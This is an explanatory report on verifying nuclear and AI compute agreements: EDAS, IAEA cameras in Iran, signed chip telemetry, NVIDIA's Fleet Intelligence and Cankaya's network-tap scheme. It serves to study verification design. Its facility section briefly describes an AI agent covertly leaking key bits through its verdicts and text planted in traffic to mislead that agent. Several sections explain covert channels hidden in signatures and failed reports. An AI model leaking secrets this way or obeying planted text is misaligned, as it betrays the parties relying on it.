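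The inspector needs what *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, a summary of the project, calls a "secure, true, and complete replica", and the operator needs to know that the box will not endanger the plant. Sandia therefore isolated the box electrically so that it cannot put a signal onto the operator's line. If the box loses power, the operator's instrument keeps working as before. The operator can also bypass the box by unplugging both cables and connecting them to each other.

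That last feature shows how the operator's safety can conflict with the inspector's confidence. The prototype cannot detect a disconnected cable. If an operator bypassed the box for ten minutes and moved a uranium cylinder past the barcode reader, the inspector would still receive heartbeats, and the reader would appear idle. A later version was to have a case that shows tampering, but an operator could unplug a cable without opening it.

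The prototype also shares the weakness of Sandia's second-generation monitor, because it sends its public key to the inspector's computer when it connects. The two agree on an encryption key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard method that does not by itself verify the identity of either side. An operator who intercepted the connection could set up one key with the prototype and another with the inspector. This would require intercepting traffic on a USB cable, which is harder than intercepting a message on the plant's network. A signing authority would solve the problem.

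A false reading from the operator's sensor would still receive a valid signature. The best argument for EDAS is that the operator uses the same data to run the plant. If it changed a scale's output to hide missing uranium, its own computer would also receive the false weight. A determined operator could keep a second set of readings, but it would have to do so consistently and without its staff knowing. The inspector's copy of the data is most useful alongside the inspector's own instruments, as Thomas and colleagues intend. If an IAEA detector and the operator's scale disagree, the inspector can ask about that specific discrepancy.

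Tests began at Sandia, and a field trial followed at Springfields, a British nuclear fuel plant, between March and November 2015. In *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, Thomas, Baldwin and Hymel list its goals as showing that the copies were useful, finding unforeseen problems and checking that operators could accept the system. These goals test whether the system is practical with a willing operator, not whether it resists cheating.

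### The recordings Iran kept

In Iran, the IAEA tried letting the host keep the inspector's records. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA had installed cameras in places such as the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021, after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions, Iran stopped carrying out the deal's monitoring provisions. Under a temporary understanding with the IAEA, the cameras would keep recording for up to three months, but Iran would hold the recordings. Iranian officials said they would hand over the recordings if the sanctions ended and otherwise erase them.

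The understanding allowed more time for diplomacy. Iran handed over no images while negotiations continued, and the IAEA could hope to fill the gap later. The two sides extended the understanding by a month, and then it expired. In September 2021 they agreed that inspectors could service the cameras and replace the storage cards, which would stay in Iran under the seals of both sides.

The joint seals protected stored recordings reasonably well against alteration, because neither side could open the cards secretly. They did not protect recordings that had never reached storage. In June 2021 an attack damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, and the IAEA could not recover the storage card from a camera destroyed there. If the camera had sent out a signed hash of its recordings every day, the IAEA would at least have known how much was missing, and the hashes would have revealed nothing about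 the workshop.

After the attack at Karaj, Iranian officials suggested that saboteurs might have used the IAEA's cameras to help carry it out. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, rejected this. In December 2021, before installing replacement cameras, the IAEA agreed to let Iranian security officials examine a sample camera with inspectors present. This was certification in the sense used for warhead detectors, but it happened only after trust had broken down.

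In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticized Iran, Iran removed 27 cameras. After that, even a complete set of recordings could not have shown how many centrifuges Iran had, which was the IAEA's main question. If the recordings showed workers making 2,000 rotors, for example, the IAEA would know that Iran had made at least 2,000, but not how many more it had made after the cameras were gone. The IAEA later told its board that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges and could not restore it.

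Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. An article on Georgia Tech's website reports that Iran ended its cooperation with the IAEA later that month and removed surveillance cameras from its centrifuge halls. The article warns that inspectors who return after such a gap may never establish what happened during it. It is unclear whether the old recordings survived, and there is no public sign that Iran released them.

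The dispute has since grown beyond the recordings. A report by the IAEA (2026) repeats its board's request for information on Iran's "inventories of centrifuges and related equipment", which is part of what the workshop cameras were meant to establish. By November 2026, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since the 2025 attacks, according to Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. The IAEA's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September.

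Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, and stressed that nobody should disclose or exploit information about its nuclear program. A state that expects air strikes has reason to worry about who sees pictures of its workshops. Signatures and seals do not address that worry, and encryption protects the pictures from outsiders but not from a state that obtains them from inside the inspecting body.

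Iran tied release of the recordings to American sanctions, which the IAEA could not lift, so the recordings became a bargaining chip. It would have been better to tie release to a fixed date or to a question that could be answered from the recordings. The cameras could also have sent encrypted recordings to Vienna as they made them, with the decryption key split among several neutral states. The IAEA could not have read the recordings without those states' help, and neither Iran nor a bomb could have destroyed them. But Iran would have had to trust the neutral states not to release the key early, and it might well have refused.

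## Telemetry reports signed by AI chips

The IAEA adds cameras to the plants it monitors, whereas an AI chip could report on itself because it already contains performance meters and a secret key for signing data. Companies train and run AI models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips linked together in a data center. A future agreement might limit the size of a training run or require chips to stay where their owner declared them. No such agreement is in force, so the evidence here comes from research proposals and from American efforts to stop the smuggling of chips to China.

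The host here is the state where the data center is located and the company that runs it. The chip's maker may be on the inspector's side. For example, NVIDIA, which designs most of the leading chips, is American.

### What a chip could report

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the most basic report "compute accounting". Meters on the chip record clock cycles or another indicator of activity. The chip generates its own key pair and signs the readings, and the inspector checks the signatures and adds up the readings.

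President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performed 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half the rated speed of NVIDIA's H100, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need 23 days to reach that threshold. A daily total of operations would therefore be enough to check compliance.

An operator could leave some chips out of the total, so O'Gara and colleagues want the inspector to know which chips formed a cluster. In one version, each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks its neighbors' identities before exchanging data with them, so it could also report those connections. But a few tampered devices could carry averaged results undetected between clusters that the operator claims are separate, and developers increasingly want to train one model across several sites.

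A chip could also report its location and a hash of its firmware. Every field tells the inspector something beyond what the agreement needs:

| Field | What the inspector wants to learn | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which registered chip made the report | How many chips a company owns and how often they fail |
| Location | Whether the chip is where its owner declared it | The site of a sensitive data center |
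| Firmware state | Whether the chip runs approved firmware | Which known security holes the owner has not yet fixed |
| Operation count | How much computing the chip has done | When a training run starts, stalls or ends |
| Links to other chips | Which chips worked together | The size of a customer's job and how the customer divided it |
| Type of workload | Whether the chip was training a model or serving users | A developer's methods and product plans |

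The last field would require the host's most revealing data and give the inspector the least reliable answer. Software would have to recognize training from clues such as steady peak activity and the pattern of traffic between chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that an operator could disguise training by adding irrelevant computation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that classifying workloads from power consumption and similar measures would be difficult against a determined state, though temporary access to the code might make it feasible.

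Coarser numbers help with the other fields. At the speed assumed above, a chip performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. If it rounds that total to the nearest 10¹⁸, the report contains the number 43, and the total for the cluster is off by about 1 percent at most. A reading every second, by contrast, would let the inspector graph the whole training run.

### Attestation in current data-center chips

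Attestation, a chip's signed statement about its own identity or state, is already a commercial feature. Cloud customers use it to check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. In May 2026, NVIDIA described how its free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, does this:

1. An agent, a small program on the owner's server, asks the chip for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
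2. The chip signs the measurements with a key whose certificate leads back to NVIDIA.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements over a secure connection to NVIDIA's attestation service.
4. The service compares them with reference values that NVIDIA creates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The check runs daily or on demand. It covers NVIDIA's two latest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, gets monitoring without attestation.

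NVIDIA therefore controls the root key, writes the firmware, sets the reference values and does the checking. This is convenient for an owner who trusts NVIDIA, but a passed check shows only that the chip is running the firmware NVIDIA intended. It doesn't help an owner who suspects that firmware, which NVIDIA supplies as compiled code that the owner can load but not easily read.

Whoever controls the root key can also endorse a chip that does not exist, and so fabricate incriminating reports. The two sides could prevent this by jointly listing every chip's public key at installation and accepting only signatures made with those keys. Even if each chip created a new key in front of both sides during installation, the host would still depend on the maker's random-number generator.

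The owner can read much of what leaves the server. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code, and owners can write sample output to a local file to see what it collects. The agent runs on the owner's machine, so the owner can look at the data before the encrypted connection begins. The agent can read the chip's state but can't change any settings.

The same arrangement gives the inspector weak assurance. NVIDIA describes signatures only on the integrity measurements. The agent also reports power, temperature, utilization and network health, and a dishonest owner could modify its published code to send invented values for all four. An agreement that relied on operation counts would need the chip itself to sign them.

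### A report that passes through the host's gateway

The parts of a better arrangement are familiar from seismic stations. The gateway is a small computer that the host owns and places on the only route from the chips to the outside world. A daily report could then work like this:

1. Both sides publish a fixed format for the report, with no spare digits.
2. The inspector sends the gateway a fresh random number, called a challenge. The gateway hashes it together with a random number of its own and passes the result to the chip.
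3. The chip fills in the fields, adds a sequence number and the hash from step 2, and signs the report.
4. The gateway checks the signature and the format, and compares the fields with the host's own records of its chips and jobs.
5. The gateway keeps a copy and releases the report at a fixed time, along with its own random number.
6. The inspector checks the signature, recomputes the hash from step 2 and looks for gaps in the sequence.

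The challenge proves that the report is fresh, since the host could not have prepared the report before the challenge arrived. The extra hashing in step 2 protects the host. Without it, the challenge would go straight into the chip as a string of meaningless bits, and a particular value could serve as a command to a hidden switch. Hashing the challenge with a number the inspector cannot predict prevents the inspector from choosing the value that the chip receives.

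In step 3, the parties should use a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each report. In step 4, the host can check a count only as precisely as its own records allow. An exact daily count takes about 66 bits, while the rounded value 43 takes six. If the host's records are accurate to one part in a thousand, it can verify roughly the first ten bits of the exact count, and the other 56 could contain anything.

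The gateway fails if the chip can send data out by another route. O'Gara and colleagues' location check begins with an encrypted connection between the chip and a distant server. If the encryption is end-to-end, the host's gateway can forward the messages but cannot read them. The host would have to insist that encryption start at the gateway, after the gateway has checked the messages.

### Location checks and the speed of light

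Location is hard to fit into this scheme because the evidence is the chip's response time. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed answer takes. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives within one millisecond of the challenge came from no more than 100 kilometers away. Several servers can narrow down the position. Internet routes are seldom straight and often congested, so the estimates are rough.

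*The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund page advocating American chip tracking, puts the accuracy of tracking at about 50 miles (80 kilometers). Light in optical fiber takes 0.8 milliseconds to travel that distance and back. A gateway that held every answer for a minute would make the measurement worthless. Even a tenth of a millisecond allowed for checking would let the host hide a chip ten kilometers farther away.

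An ordinary computer can verify a signature in about a tenth of a millisecond, so the two demands can both be met if the location answer is sent as a separate, very short message. The operation counts and other fields can wait for the daily release. If the host does not control when those reports are sent, their timing may reveal its location even if no field mentions it.

A host could extract a chip's private key and put it in a computer near the server, making the chip look closer than it is. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem with on-chip location reports. Relaying the chip's messages would not have the same effect, because the relay adds delay. The method appeals to the host because it may disclose only the chip's general area, but 80 kilometers is too coarse to distinguish a data center in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia.

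### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal adds a second processor to each AI chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, call it a guarantee processor. It would let others verify claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. Scher and Thiergart write that it could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips that chip connects to. They say it could sit in an enclosure that might destroy the AI chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024 they thought one version could be ready in less than two years and added to existing chips.

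A processor that can read the AI chip's memory can see the model itself, so the host has even more reason to want to read the reports the processor sends out. Aarne and Petrie concentrate instead on how rival states could come to trust the device. States might review an existing design, preferably open-source, and demand a justification for every choice in it, or they might design a new one together. Aarne and Petrie think the physical enclosure needs joint design most, because engineers have no good way to prove that a tamper barrier works.

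If the states cannot cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This resembles Simmons's chain of signing boxes, but has the advantage that the processors check each other, because if one hid a message in a report, its output would no longer match the other's. The comparison works only for outputs that have a single correct value, so the blocs would have to compare the reports before signing and use a signature scheme that gives each processor only one valid signature per report.

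Because of the lock, an American processor that gave one deliberately wrong answer could shut down a Chinese data center. Aarne and Petrie see a similar risk if one bloc alone builds the processor for another bloc's chips, because a flaw in its licensing function might let the builder restrict those chips. It would be safer if a mismatch stopped the report but left the chip running. The inspector would then see a gap and could ask for a visit. Aarne and Petrie guess that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent, an increase of $1,500 for a $30,000 chip. They leave the technical details of combining the processors to others.

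Existing descriptions each cover part of the gateway design. O'Gara and colleagues specify the meters, the chip's key and the signature for operation counts, but say that protecting owners' data remains an open challenge. NVIDIA's agent is a program the owner can read, but it does not sign the counts. The Action Fund promises transparent software under the owner's control, but does not specify a message format. An agreement would have to combine a signature made inside the chip with a point outside it where the data can be read, and specify the format of the messages passed between them.

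### How much could leak

An elliptic-curve signature with 256-bit keys has room for a 256-bit hidden message. If the host cannot control those bits, and each of 100,000 chips sends one signed report an hour, the fleet's 2.4 million daily reports could leak 614 million bits, or 76.8 megabytes, a day without being noticed. Stealing a one-terabyte model this way would take about 36 years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

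This is reassuring about the whole model, but much less so about anything smaller. The same channel carries 3.2 megabytes an hour, enough for half a million words of customers' prompts or a large part of a developer's training code. Its capacity also grows quickly if the reports contain sensor readings. If each chip sent 20 readings a minute, each with four unpredictable final bits, the fleet could leak 1.44 gigabytes a day, or the whole terabyte in less than two years.

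An encryption key is even smaller. A developer that encrypts its model on disk and on the network might use a 256-bit key, which fits in a single report. A spy who has already copied the encrypted model needs only that key to read it. Limiting each report to one hidden bit would barely help, because 256 chips could send one bit each and deliver the key within the hour.

Even a fleet whose reports contain no spare bits could leak the key through which reports fail. There are more than 2²⁵⁶ ways to choose 14 reports out of 2.4 million, so the choice of 14 failures can encode the key. If every chip held the key, each could work out from it whether its own report should fail that day. No host would notice the resulting failure rate of about 0.0006 percent. The gateway can hide most of these failures by querying a chip that fails to report until it answers, so that the inspector sees only the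 final report. When a chip fails permanently, the host could withdraw a few healthy ones with it to obscure which one failed.

Counting bits therefore protects a model's weights well but a key poorly. To protect keys, the host should want the part of the chip that writes reports to have no access to the memory and keys used for customers' work. This is easy to require of a simple operation counter but much harder of a guarantee processor that takes snapshots of memory. That processor would at least need a separate key for each file, so that a leaked key would open only one file.

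### American chip-tracking legislation and NVIDIA's software

The closest real test of chip reporting is an American dispute over chip smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and others introduced in May 2025, would make chipmakers track where their advanced AI chips are and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft lets chipmakers comply through facility inspections, company attestations (declarations by people, not chips) or location signals from the chips themselves.

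The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that NVIDIA staff had told him privately that they could meet them. His account is the only evidence, and he said they put nothing in writing. The bill deals only with locating chips. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a license in order to operate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

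By 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act had bipartisan support but had not become law. Several lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group gave up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass. He favors such measures, so his estimate may be too high.

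The scandal concerned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an executive of Megaspeed, a customer the Justice Department is investigating over smuggling. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang told senators on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers with NVIDIA chips into China, but he denied that the company had knowingly diverted any.

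On 30 November, before Congress acted, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to run Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the service already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that NVIDIA has not said how it will enforce the rule or punish violations.

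The tool can estimate a chip's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the method as a combination of server telemetry and communication delay. A customer who reads all of the agent's code would learn what the agent sends, but not what NVIDIA infers from the delay. Customers can probably see the resulting location, though, because the release notes for NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* list a location field.

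The history of this software gives a cautious host grounds for concern. NVIDIA introduced it in late 2025 as an "opt-in" service for spotting overheating and faulty chips. A year later, some foreign customers had to accept it, and Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, presented it to the Senate as a technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". The software may be the same, but its purpose changed without customers having a say. One seller of NVIDIA systems in Malaysia told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips. This shows how much buyers want the chips, but it is weak evidence that they consider the reports harmless.

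### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip and supply documents. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and to claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It did not publish technical evidence of a backdoor.

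NVIDIA denied the allegation and followed with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Morales (2026) notes in *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* that the company has also denied installing "secret tracking devices". Outsiders cannot verify these denials from the statements alone, and a signature from the chip would not have helped, because the regulator doubted NVIDIA, which controls the root key.

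Supporters of tracking think that openness can settle the matter. According to the Action Fund, the owner would control the software, which would measure only a signal's travel time and could not read what a chip was computing. It would use the channels that chips already use for attestation. The Action Fund contrasts this software with the Clipper Chip, which critics cite as a precedent. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the American government. The critics' comparison seems unfair, because the owner can read the tracking software and it handles no secrets.

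The page's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches is too strong. The clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as requiring them, so NVIDIA or a later law could still introduce one. The page also counts it as an advantage that a software update alone could add location checks to chips already sold. A Chinese operator would see this as a risk, because the maker could add other functions the same way. An agreement on readable reports would therefore have to cover updates too, and let the host examine each one and keep the old version until it had finished.

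A gateway would largely have answered the regulator's question about tracking. If an H20 could reach the outside world only through a Chinese computer, in a format that computer could read, it could not report its position without the operator's knowledge, unless someone had hidden a radio on the board. A gateway could not have ruled out remote shutdown, because a switch set to trigger on a date needs no incoming message, and one set to trigger on a rare pattern in the customer's own data could receive its command through ordinary work. In either case, the outgoing reports would look normal until the chip stopped.

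Taking sample chips apart is not much use, because a modern GPU contains tens of billions of transistors and the host would be looking for the few thousand that form a hidden switch. Running a batch for a year with its clock set a year ahead helps a little, because it would trigger a switch tied to a date in that period. A host that still distrusts the chips can buy domestic ones, as Beijing already wants Chinese companies to do.

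If China fills its data centers with Chinese chips, the problem shifts to the American inspector, who has no reason to believe reports signed by chips whose root keys and firmware a Chinese company controls. Paired processors would address both cases, but they would require joint production, which neither government has proposed. An easier option is to rely less on the chip and measure more outside it, for example on the network cables that connect the machines.

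## Network taps whose records stay with the host

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. With taps on a data center's network, an inspector could learn what the chips were working on without relying on the chips' own reports. But the same cables carry customers' prompts and the developer's model, so the host could not let the copies leave the building.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It proposes that the host keep the readable traffic and the inspector receive only signed hashes of it. The inspector would later pick some of the hashes at random, and the host would have to produce the matching traffic in a closed facility on its own site, where each side has computers that it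 trusts. No confidential data would leave the site, even in encrypted form.

The taps themselves are ordinary technology. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its trading traffic because European rules require such records.

### Which cables to tap

The chips in a cluster exchange intermediate results faster than anyone could store them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mainly at RAND, puts the traffic between servers at around 100 gigabytes a second. At that rate, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

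Cankaya therefore puts the taps farther out. A pod of a few hundred chips sits inside a boundary that only tapped cables cross. Prompts, answers and files pass the taps, while the fast traffic between chips stays inside. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. If each request and its answer took up 10 kilobytes, a day's record would be 170 terabytes, which would fit on fewer than ten large hard drives.

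The cables also carry software, model files and maintenance sessions, and nobody outside the industry seems to know in what proportions. Cankaya's cost estimate assumes that the total is at most about 100 times the customer traffic, which could still mean more than 800 drives a day. The host could avoid storing much of this by regenerating it. If a server loads the same model file every morning, the host needs to store only one copy, provided its network software always splits the file into packets the same way. Ordinary network software doesn't do this, but according to Cankaya, forthcoming research has demonstrated a version that does.

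Training is harder to monitor because a single run may occupy a whole cluster. The boundary would then have to enclose the cluster, or the inspector would have to sample the fast traffic inside it.

### One challenge from the prompt to the verdict

Suppose a customer sends a prompt today and the inspector asks about it in six months. Cankaya's system would handle it as follows:

1. **Capture.** The prompt enters the pod and the answer leaves it on a tapped cable, mixed with other traffic. The tap hashes the packets in groups, without knowing where one prompt ends and the next begins.
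2. **Commitment.** The tap signs the hashes and sends them out on an optical fiber. A splitter, which is little more than two strands of glass fused together, gives the host the same signal that goes to the inspector. The host recomputes every hash from its own copy of the traffic.
3. **Storage.** The host keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each run of hashes covers.
4. **Choice of sample.** The inspector picks hashes at random and sends the list to the facility over a one-way link.
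5. **Disclosure.** The host feeds in the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the computation. At least three small clusters receive identical copies. The host trusts one of them, the inspector another and a third party the last.
6. **Recomputation.** Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the stated model on the prompt and compares the result with the recorded answer. Software then checks whether the agreement allowed that model and that use.
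7. **Answer.** The clusters compare verdicts, and only a verdict they agree on leaves the facility. If nothing is wrong, it may simply repeat the challenged hashes. Otherwise it can point to the hashes of the suspicious data.

| Step | What the host can read | What the inspector can read |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | All the traffic | Nothing |
| Commitment | The traffic and the hashes | The hashes |
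| Storage | The traffic and the full manifest | Labels such as "file download", if the host offers them |
| Choice of sample | The list of chosen hashes | The list of chosen hashes |
| Disclosure and recomputation | The chosen traffic | Nothing, although the inspector's cluster processes the traffic |
| Answer | The verdict | The verdict |

As at a seismic station, the taps should use a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message. They send no time stamps, because the last digits could hide data. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive.

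As with redacted photographs, the host should give the tap a random value to mix into each hash. Otherwise an inspector with a stolen copy of a model could hash it in slices and find out whether the host's servers had loaded it, especially if the host's software always cut files into packets the same way.

A challenge can fail because the host cannot produce traffic that matches the hash, and this counts against the host immediately. If the traffic matches but the recomputation gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the workload, or something may have broken. If the clusters disagree with one another, nothing leaves the facility and both sides investigate. A cluster could be rigged to disagree, leaking one bit to the inspector each time, so Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many such disagreements to tolerate.

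### Repeating a computation exactly

Two computers that run the same model on the same prompt often get slightly different numbers. AI chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, how the operator divided the model among chips, and the batch size, which is the number of prompts the chips processed together.

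The match must be exact. Otherwise, the host could hide information in the differences, and the three clusters might disagree about an honest record. Cankaya proposes that the host log everything that affects the rounding, of which only the batch size, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment. A different type of computer could then imitate the original order of additions. Cankaya reports doing this for Qwen3 4B, a small model with about four billion parameters, using an emulator that is not yet optimized for speed.

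Speed matters because emulating an AI chip takes around 10,000 times as much computation as the original work, according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed. At that rate, recomputing 10,000 of the fleet's 17 billion daily requests would take as much work as answering 100 million, or about 0.6 percent of what the fleet does. The host could spare that much computing, but each of the three clusters would need the equivalent of about 1,200 chips, and Cankaya hopes to fit the whole facility into as few as three server racks.

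Using the same type of chip as the host would be much faster, but the inspector may suspect that the chip is rigged. Cankaya would put a small, simple computer in charge of it. This computer gives the chip the prompt and the model but withholds the answer that the host recorded, because a rigged chip could just repeat it. The computer then compares the two answers itself.

The fallback is zero-knowledge proofs of the computation, which would keep the inspector's machines away from the data altogether. One system takes about 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a hundred GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. But the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet made them reproduce a chip's rounding exactly.

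### Sampling 1 percent of the links

If the inspector checks the traffic on a random 1 percent of the links every hour, a violation on one link has a 99 percent chance of escaping the sample in any given hour. The chance that a violation lasting 300 hours escapes every sample is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of sampling it at least once.

This calculation assumes that the inspector draws a new sample every hour. If the inspector chose 1 percent of the links once and kept to them, the chance of detection would stay at 1 percent however long the violation lasted. The host must also commit to the hour's traffic before learning which links the inspector chose, or it could clean up the records for those links.

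For a sample to detect a violation, the violation must be visible in every hour's record and the software must recognize it. If the software recognizes it only half the time, the 95 percent chance of detection falls to 78 percent. Duration matters even more, since the inspector would have only a 21 percent chance of sampling a violation that lasted one day. Spreading the work out does not help the host much, because in a data center with 10,000 links, using 300 of them for one hour carries about the same risk of being sampled as using one for 300 hours.

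The least realistic assumption is that the inspector checks all the traffic from each sampled hour. A link that carries 12.5 gigabytes a second moves 45 terabytes an hour, so the inspector could open only a few groups of packets. If the violation made up a tenth of the link's traffic and the inspector opened one group from each sampled hour, the chance of finding it within 300 hours would be 26 percent. Opening 30 groups from each sampled hour would raise the chance to about 94 percent.

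The number of checks needed to show that violations fall below a given percentage of requests does not grow with the size of the fleet. Cankaya calculates that about 11,000 clean checks in a day show, with 95 percent confidence, that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. But at 17 billion requests a day, that still allows for nearly 5 million violations. A host that made 100,000 forbidden requests a day would have a 6 percent chance of being detected each day, and about an 85 percent chance over a month. A single request for help with a weapon would almost certainly go undetected.

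Sampling therefore suits limits on large training runs or on the mass use of an unapproved model, but it is a poor way to enforce a ban on particular answers. Cankaya argues that sampling deters secret cheating because a government would have to escape every check. That deterrent doesn't work against cheating that takes only an afternoon, though it does against a scheme that takes months.

### Traffic that avoids the taps

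The hashes can all be correct while the host runs a secret job whose data never cross a tapped cable. To prevent this, Cankaya would isolate the monitored machines with an air gap, leaving the tapped cables as their only connection to the outside. Guards and cameras would watch for extra wiring, and filters and deliberate radio noise would weaken signals sent through the air or the power lines.

Cankaya thinks keeping such hidden channels below a few kilobits a second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, moving a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but the same channel could carry nearly two million words of text a day. The air gap is therefore far better at stopping hidden training than at stopping a small group from secretly using a model that is already inside.

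The host could also hide messages in the headers or timing of the tapped packets. An active warden, here a device on the cable, would rewrite the headers and even out the timing. Researchers at Rice University built one from a programmable switch. Cankaya wants a version with fixed circuits, which would be harder to subvert, but nobody has made one yet.

Resource accounting is a way to detect work that the host did not declare. In one of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector calculates how many chip-hours the declared jobs needed and compares this with the hours the chips ran. Suppose 1,000 chips run for a day, or 24,000 chip-hours, and the host declares 3.6 × 10²² operations. Chips rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second that achieve half their rated speed would need 20,000 chip-hours, which leaves 4,000 unexplained. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they would need 25,000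 chip-hours, so no hours would be unexplained. Actual rates range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, so a host with unusually efficient software could hide a good deal of work.

Memory wiping is meant to remove data left over from a secret job, such as an undeclared model that the host wants to use again. The inspector fills the machine's memory with random data, then asks for the contents of random positions and times the replies. A server that had kept the model would not have room for all the random data and would have to fetch some of it from elsewhere. Reading its own memory takes roughly 0.1 microseconds, while fetching from another server takes one or two. Cankaya estimates that wiping a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and wiping its solid-state drives would take hours. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun experiments on wiping. But to Cankaya's knowledge,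 nobody has yet shown that an inspector can distinguish one server's memory from another's by timing replies over the network.

### Keeping secrets inside the facility

The host faces more risk in the facility than at the taps, because the inspector's own computers handle the host's secrets there. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. Comparing the outputs of machines with different parts and software helps guard against such leaks, as it would with paired guarantee processors, and also protects the inspector from a false verdict.

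A rigged transmitter could also hide a signal in the light, for example in tiny changes of wavelength. The host therefore converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back into new light, and sends it on at fixed or random times. A second splitter returns a copy to the inspector's device, which checks that the host did not change the message.

Keeping the records with the host does not protect its secrets if the host does not know what the inspector's software checks. Software can check some rules mechanically, such as whether a model is on an approved list. Other rules need judgment, and Cankaya suggests using AI agents for these, which would read the records and return a short verdict. If the inspector kept the agent's instructions secret, it could have the agent report one bit of an encryption key at a time, and would have a 256-bit key after 256 innocent-looking answers.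 So the host should see and approve every program that runs in the facility, although this makes it easier for the host to prepare records that fool the program. The host could also mislead the agent by planting text in the traffic.

### The RAND and Oxford versions

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes two approaches to a similar scheme. In one, networking equipment makes commitments to all the traffic that passes through it. The other relies on security features already built into some AI chips. In both, the host sends encrypted data to a neutral data center that the parties build and guard together.

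| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the taps record | Random samples of traffic between servers or chips | Commitments to all the traffic | Hashes of all traffic into and out of a pod |
| Where the check happens | Secured chips on the site or elsewhere | A neutral data center | Three small clusters on the host's site |
| Readiness | Interpreting the tapped data is an unsolved problem | Not possible today for data-center rules | Many of the parts exist, but not the combined system |
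| Cost | Possibly millions of devices | Unknown at large scale | Should stay below 10 percent of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1 percent |
| Time | Pilots first, then expert attacks, then mass production | Perhaps several months for devices, a few years for the whole system | Should take weeks or months to deploy |
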